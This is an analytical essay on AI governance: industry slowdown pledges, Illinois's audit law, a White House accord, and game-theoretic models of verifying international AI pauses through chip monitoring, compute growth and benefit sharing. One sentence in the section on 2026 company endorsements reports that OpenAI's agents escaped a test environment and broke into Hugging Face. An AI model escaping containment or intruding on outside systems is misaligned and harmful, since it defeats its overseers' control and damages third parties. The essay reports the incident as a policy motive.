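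The change was smaller than it looked, because the old policy already let Anthropic loosen its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund think it is better to admit this than to keep a promise the company would probably not honour. But they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and they argue that if the problem really is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Later in 2026, Anthropic called for mandatory outside testing and a government agency with the power to block dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

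Anthropic has since slowed down without an agreement. On 30 November Amodei announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making the model behave as intended). It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. Meanwhile, Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. A pure free-rider would not have accepted these delays, although better security also protects Anthropic's models from theft.

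The same announcement contains the clearest evidence of racing. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to make every developer wait 60 to 90 days. So Anthropic waits much less time on its own than it says it would accept if its competitors had to wait too.

### What the companies endorsed in 2026

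In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training. Later that month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary. OpenAI endorsed it as a company, but spoke of a need to slow down "at some point in the future" (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signatories did not have to agree on when to slow down, by how much, or who would go first.

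Amodei was more specific in "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay he published on 12 September. He proposed that:

- outside evaluators work permanently inside each frontier company, with access like an employee's;
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress;
- democratic governments then seek agreements with others, including China.

Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to control the pace of frontier AI development and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that this does not commit him to any policy. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed a version of the idea. Nobody publicly proposed a figure for how fast the companies should go.

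Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not endorse a slowdown. He argued that developers already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour, because consumers will not buy a dangerous product. If he is right, an agreement would not add much. But customers have little reason to reward precautions they never see.

Altman's promise was the most concrete result, and it did not need a formal agreement. Amodei says competitors often copy Anthropic's safety practices once job candidates mention them as a reason for choosing Anthropic. Such imitation works for measures that take a company little time. It is less likely to produce a long delay, since the first company to delay could lose its position before the others follow.

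### Whom would a slowdown favour?

The answer depends on the form the slowdown takes. The effects in this table are inferences from the companies' positions, not claims that the companies have made:

| Measure | Likely to favour | Likely to burden most |
|---|---|---|
| A freeze on more capable models | Developers already in the lead | Developers trying to catch up |
| A wait before new models help build the next ones | Developers that use AI less in their research | Developers that use it most |
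| Audits and embedded evaluators | Large companies that can spread the cost | Start-ups |
| A power to withdraw dangerous models | Developers that keep their weights private | Developers of open-weight models |

In September, Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* judged that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the frontier. Both would therefore have gained from a freeze, and critics suspect that this is its purpose. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, accused the two companies of using safety as a pretext for a cartel. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would crush new companies and that open models may be the greatest long-term threat to Anthropic's business.

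Self-interest explains some of the responses better than others. Zuckerberg declined to endorse a slowdown, as we would expect from the head of a company that was behind. Musk supported Amodei even though his own company was also behind, but he did so in only three words and gave up nothing by it. Amodei's proposed waiting period would probably hurt Anthropic more than most companies, since Claude writes over 80 per cent of the code that goes into Anthropic's systems. That is some evidence of sincerity, but a company can believe a danger is real and still prefer a remedy that serves its own interests.

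The companies disagree more openly about open-weight models. Anthropic did not sign a July industry letter defending open models (Willison, 2026). In its own position, published three days later, the company said it had never called for a ban but wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of someone else's). Distillation lets trailing developers catch up cheaply, so a crackdown would protect leading developers' profits. It could also stop dangerous capabilities from spreading to models with weaker safeguards.

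### Who pays for an audit in Illinois

Illinois's Senate Bill 315, enacted in 2026, is the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A frontier developer must pay for an independent audit every year if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audit requirement starts in 2028. California and New York use the same revenue threshold but do not require audits.

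The revenue threshold exempts start-ups. If an audit cost $5 million a year, that would be 1 per cent of revenue for a company earning $500 million, the Illinois threshold, and 0.01 per cent for one earning $50 billion. More intrusive checks could cost far more. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year, to act as an evaluator. That would be 40 per cent of the revenue of a company at the Illinois threshold.

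Anthropic supported SB 315 but has proposed a different federal threshold. Its rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Four invented developers show how the two definitions allocate the burden:

| Developer | Covered by the Illinois audit duty? | Covered by Anthropic's proposal? |
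|---|---|---|
| Market leader: 5 × 10²⁶ operations, $20 billion in AI revenue | Yes | Yes |
| Start-up: 2 × 10²⁶ operations, $100 million in revenue, $1.5 billion in research spending | No | Yes |
| Division of a large group: 2 × 10²⁶ operations, $200 million in AI revenue, $800 million in research spending, $50 billion in group revenue | Yes | No |
| Efficient developer: 5 × 10²⁵ operations, $2 billion in AI revenue | No | Yes |

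Anthropic would probably have to comply under either definition, so its choice mainly affects which competitors must comply too. Its definition would cover well-funded start-ups and developers that achieve a lot with less compute. There is a good safety reason to cover them, because a cheaply trained model can be just as dangerous, but a market leader would also want these competitors covered.

The rules will cover more models even if the thresholds stay the same. A handful of models now exceed 10²⁶ operations, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

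### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent committee of the board. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and the leaders of Microsoft, AMD and Palantir attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The article does not explain why, and they may not have been asked to sign.

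The accord has much in common with SB 315, but it is voluntary and leaves out most of what the companies might have argued about. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not create a common auditor or specify a method of testing. It also does not limit the pace of development, and Zuckerberg, who had not endorsed a slowdown, praised it. Like the Bletchley Declaration, the accord requires too little of its signatories to show whether they have overcome free-riding or their disagreements over terms.

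The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and stated that it may later make sense to turn the measures into law. As of early December, they do not appear to have published a common standard. Anthropic's delay and Google's run of releases both came after the accord and were compatible with it.

### Would national rules be enough?

A federal law could solve the enforcement problem among American companies. It would bind those that refuse to cooperate, which is Amodei's main argument for regulation. Companies would also not need a private agreement that might break competition law.

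The dispute over terms would move to Congress. OpenAI supports a framework proposed by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and says it is open to a separate Senate proposal. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against varying state laws, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls a costly burden. A single federal law would save developers from following several sets of rules, but a weak one could cancel Illinois's audits. Amodei opposes a broad override of state laws, according to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

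National rules might be enough for audits and incident reports, which need not delay development much, but they may not be enough for limits on pace. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A wait of 60 to 90 days for each new frontier model would equal between a sixth and a half of that lead. The actual loss would be smaller because developers could continue other work while they waited, but a government that wants to stay ahead would still ask what China will do.

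Amodei proposes slowing AI development in the United States while restricting China's access to chips and American models. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called this an attempt to preserve American dominance and exclude China from AI governance. A national limit on the pace of development would therefore leave the American and Chinese governments with the question the companies could not settle.

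## What each diagnosis implies for the design of an agreement

If free-riding or cheating is blocking an AI agreement, negotiators need ways to detect violations and to penalise countries that break the rules or stay out. If the parties disagree over terms, negotiators need something to trade. A remedy for one problem can also ease or worsen the other.

### Certifying countries and closing markets

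Nordhaus's climate club would put tariffs on countries that refuse to join. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed a similar penalty for AI in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. A new International AI Organization would check whether each country's regulation met international standards, and would certify the country, not its companies. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export AI chips to them.

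Aviation already works partly this way. The US regulator stops foreign airlines from adding flights to the United States if their home country's safety oversight falls short of international standards.

Certification makes staying out expensive. It may also reduce the dangers of inspection, because the organisation could examine a country's regulators and leave them to examine the models. But it covers only civilian AI, and a government that helped a developer hide a training run could keep its certificate until someone found out.

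The import ban would be hard to apply. A carmaker may use AI in design, accounting and customer service, so a strict ban could cover almost anything, while a narrow one would be easy to evade. The ban would also work better against small countries than against the United States and China, the two that matter most. A club that excluded either one would have to give up a great deal of trade, so its threat might not be credible.

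Members would also have to agree on the standard first. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that some countries ban things outright, while others permit them subject to conditions. Peru, Chile, France, Germany and Singapore use only outright bans. An agreement written in one form does not fit easily into the law of a country that uses the other, so some countries would have to change their laws more than others to earn a certificate.

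Trade penalties can also change the terms of the agreement. When A and B could divide 10 points and each got 2 without a deal, Nash's solution gave them 5 each. If B closes its market and A's no-agreement payoff falls to 0, the solution gives A 4 and B 6, the same split as in draft 2. A club that pushes a country into worse terms will need better inspectors, because a country with a smaller share has more to gain by cheating.

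### Monitoring built into chips

The chips themselves could help inspectors. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a security processor attached to each AI chip. It could prove what the chip had computed or block computations that broke agreed rules. Rivals who distrusted each other could each supply a processor, and the chip would lock if the two gave different results.

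Their model asks when two powers would keep such an agreement. Cooperation is worth 1 to each. Winning an AI race is worth W, and both losing and a catastrophe are worth 0. If p is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and q is the chance that the first country to cheat wins a race that does not, neither country gains by cheating as long as:

W × (1 − p) × q < 1

In their example, W is 1.5 and p is 10 per cent, so cheating is worthwhile only if q exceeds 74 per cent. Aarne and Petrie think monitoring could be fast enough to keep q below that.

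A country that is already ahead faces the same calculation. With the values in their example, a country with an 80 per cent chance of winning expects 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from racing, slightly more than the 1 it gets from the agreement, although they say that joining might still suit it. It would join if the risk of catastrophe were above about 17 per cent, or if the laggard made a concession.

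The table extends their calculation to other values, assuming that a concession costs the laggard as much as it benefits the leader:

| Value of winning | Risk of catastrophe | Leader's expected value from racing | Concession the leader needs | Most the laggard would concede |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 10% | 0.90 | None | 0.78 |
| 1.5 | 10% | 1.08 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1.5 | 20% | 0.96 | None | 0.76 |
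| 2 | 10% | 1.44 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 10% | 2.16 | 1.16 | 0.46 |

In the second row, a small concession from the laggard is enough, and it would still leave the laggard much better off than racing, from which it expects only 0.27. In the last row, no concession is large enough. But making a concession gives the laggard more reason to cheat. If it gave up 0.1, the agreement would be worth 0.9 to it, and it would cheat if its chance of winning by cheating were above 67 per cent instead of 74.

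These results depend heavily on W, which nobody can measure. Aarne and Petrie set W at 1.5 as a compromise between governments that want ever more resources and governments that mainly want to keep what they have. They acknowledge that a state would probably rather lose to a rival than be destroyed, and that allowing for this could make cheating more tempting.

### How growing compute shortens the time to respond

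*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) argues that a pause becomes harder to enforce the longer it lasts. Gan models two countries that stop developing more capable AI systems but keep adding chips, so their compute doubles every six months. The gap between their systems stays the same, but a country that secretly resumed development would advance faster than it could have at the start of the pause.

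In his main example, the follower is six months behind the leader. If it starts cheating when the pause begins, it needs 12 months to catch up, because it learns mostly from the leader's work and has less left to learn as the gap closes. If it started a year into the pause, it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months. The leader has that long to discover the violation and restart its own programme.

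Each country gets 2.5 points from cooperating, 1 from an open race and 3.2 from cheating without being caught in time. A country caught in time gets 1, so deterring cheating requires at least a 32 per cent chance of catching it in time. As the time to respond shrinks, inspectors have to search more intensively to keep that chance, which costs more. No country will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 points it gains from avoiding a race, and after 18.9 months the necessary monitoring costs more than that.

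The date moves a great deal when Gan changes the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes the leader two months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind | Never possible |

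Halving the cost of monitoring is enough to sustain the pause for all 36 planned months. After month 31.8, a party that cheated could not catch up before the pause ended.

Greater danger does not always make an agreement easier to enforce. In a scenario Gan uses, a race carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe, so the leader would at first rather let the follower cheat than restart the race. The leader's threat to restart becomes credible only after about six months, when safety research has made a race more survivable, and cooperation is then possible only until month 10.4. In Fearon's model, by contrast, a worse no-agreement outcome always makes a deal easier to enforce.

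The exact months mean little, because Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration. He also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, although in his main example the leader would still reach the final level of capability first after restarting. But the mechanism does not depend on those numbers. A pause that limits training but lets countries keep buying chips will need faster detection every year. A limit on new chips would probably make the time available for detection shrink more slowly.

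### Trading, adjusting and splitting equally

None of this would help A and B choose between their two drafts. One way to settle such a dispute is to link issues that the parties value differently. For example, control of testing might be worth 3 points to A and 1 to B, while the choice of threshold is worth 1 to A and 3 to B. If they toss a coin for each issue, each country's expected score is 2 points. If A controls testing and B chooses the threshold, each gets 3. However, once the issues are linked, a quarrel over one could hold up both.

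Equal limits are another option. Schelling pointed out that negotiators often settle on an outcome, which he called a focal point, simply because it stands out. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their medium-range ground-launched missiles. Zero was an obvious number, even though the Soviet Union had to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

There is more than one obvious way to define equal limits on AI chips. If B has 5 million chips and A has 1 million, an equal ceiling of 2 million would make B give up 3 million and let A double its stock, while an equal cut of 20 per cent would preserve B's five-to-one advantage. Each country could sincerely call the rule it prefers equal treatment.

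Governments can agree on a formula to avoid repeatedly renegotiating a number. Scholefield and colleagues cite a recommendation by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler to revise compute thresholds as often as every couple of months. Governments would be bargaining almost constantly if they negotiated every revision, but they could agree instead that the threshold will fall on a fixed schedule.

For example, a threshold could start at 10²⁵ operations and halve every year. If B's largest training runs use 10²⁶ operations and A's use 5 × 10²⁴, the rule covers only B at first but reaches A after a year. A gets time to prepare, and B knows that A's exemption will end. A could still refuse to comply once the rule covered it, so the formula needs enforcement too.

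### Sharing the benefits of AI

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, distinguish three things that countries with frontier AI could share. The last column is an inference about what each would do to the balance of power:

| What is shared | Examples | Likely effect on the recipient's own AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Resources for development | Chips, data, skilled staff, training methods | Large, and hard to reverse once the recipient has learned the methods |
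| Access to AI systems | Applications, paid or subsidised online access, open models | Smaller, and reversible unless the recipient has the weights |
| Financial proceeds | A share of company profits or tax revenue | Indirect, since money can buy chips |

Most proposals would share the gains from advanced AI with low- and middle-income countries. Dennis and colleagues suggest making access conditional on following safety rules, as the United States did with peaceful nuclear technology under its "Atoms for Peace" programme. This would address both free-riding and the dispute over gains, because poorer countries would receive a larger share and would lose it if they broke the rules. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) also combines a global moratorium on advanced AI development with a mechanism for sharing benefits among members.

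The offer has to be worth more than what recipients can already buy. By January 2025, people in most countries could use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, so ordinary access would be a weak inducement. Subsidised chips or electricity would be worth more. Recipients might also worry about depending on a provider that could later cut them off, or threaten to do so to demand political support.

Some governments may reject the idea of an exchange. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. A government that agrees will believe it is already owed access, and may resent having to accept inspections to get it.

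Sharing capability with a rival is riskier. Dennis and colleagues note that, in some race models, sharing could narrow the gap and tempt a country to race when it would otherwise have given up. In Aarne and Petrie's example, a laggard with a 20 per cent chance of winning has an expected value of 0.27 from racing. If shared chips raised its chance to 45 per cent, its expected value would rise to 0.61 and the leader's would fall from 1.08 to 0.74. The laggard could then demand better terms, which is the commitment problem again. A leader that foresees this may refuse to share.

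Sharing the proceeds could instead make racing less attractive. In the RAND example, the winner of the race gets 10 points and the runner-up gets 2, and a country that accelerates alone raises its expected payoff by 2.4 points, before counting the added danger. If the winner gave 2 of its points to the runner-up, that gain would fall to 1.2. But the winner's promise to share would face the same commitment problem.

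The safest things to share with a rival are ones that protect both sides without helping the rival catch up. For instance, the United States shares satellite tracking data with China because a collision in orbit could harm both countries. Warnings about AI incidents and some defences against cyberattacks might qualify, although a good defence can also reveal how to attack.

### How long should an agreement last?

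Finke recommends that a limit on training compute last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit for two years or let it end. A country could withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long, so members would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement started building one.

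A short agreement should lower the stakes of bargaining. In the example from Fearon's model, two countries choose between deals that split a yearly gain 0.7 to 0.3, and they take four years on average to settle on a permanent one. Getting the better deal for only five years is worth about 1.6 points instead of 4. If the countries expect to bargain from scratch when it expires, the average delay falls to about 1.6 years. (Fearon does not model this case, but his method extends to it.)

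However, the countries would go through another standoff after every five-year term. They would spend roughly five of the first 20 years without a rule, compared with a single four-year delay before a permanent agreement. They could avoid these gaps by keeping the old terms in force during negotiations, but that would raise the stakes of the first negotiation again.

How a fixed term affects enforcement depends on whether the parties expect to renew. If they do, and cheating would rule out renewal, the five-year deal in this example can withstand a detection lag of up to about 4.4 years, the same as a permanent deal. If they do not, a country can cheat without fear of punishment once less time remains than it takes to detect cheating. Finke adds that developers who expect the limit to end would spend its last months preparing to resume, and that a fixed end date would give lobbyists something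 to organise around.

Finke's five years are also much longer than the 18.9 months in Gan's main example. But the agreements differ, since Finke would limit the size of training runs and Gan would stop capability research completely. Both papers still suggest holding reviews well before the agreement ends, so that governments can tighten inspections as compute grows. Gan thinks repeated renewals could make cooperation easier, but he does not work out what happens in that case.

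### What a wrong diagnosis costs

In the original example, A and B each get 2 without a rule. If they each spend half a point on an inspectorate and then cannot agree which draft it should enforce, they end up with 1.5 each. Better inspection can even prolong such a dispute, as in Fearon's model.

The opposite mistake can do more harm. Suppose they choose draft 2, and B pays A 1 point in advance so that each expects 5. Without inspectors, both still cheat, so A ends up with 3 points and B, which has already paid, with only 1. B may then be much less willing to pay for the next agreement.

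Some enforcement tools also create new disputes over terms. Aarne and Petrie consider chips whose rules expire unless the parties approve an update. Because the chips would stop working if talks failed, every party would have a reason to settle. But any party with a veto could demand concessions. If updates instead needed approval from a majority of three blocs, two of them could hold out together against the third.

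A few measures help with both problems, such as a yearly payment to the country with the smaller share that stops if that country cheats. The Montreal Protocol came close to this with its fund for poorer countries, and it also restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

Matched safety research could do the same for two rivals. In Gan's example, it makes cooperation safer for both countries, so the agreement is more valuable and cheating is less tempting. It would also be a fairly even exchange if each country did its own research and let the other verify it. But inspectors would have to tell safety research from capability research, and the two overlap.
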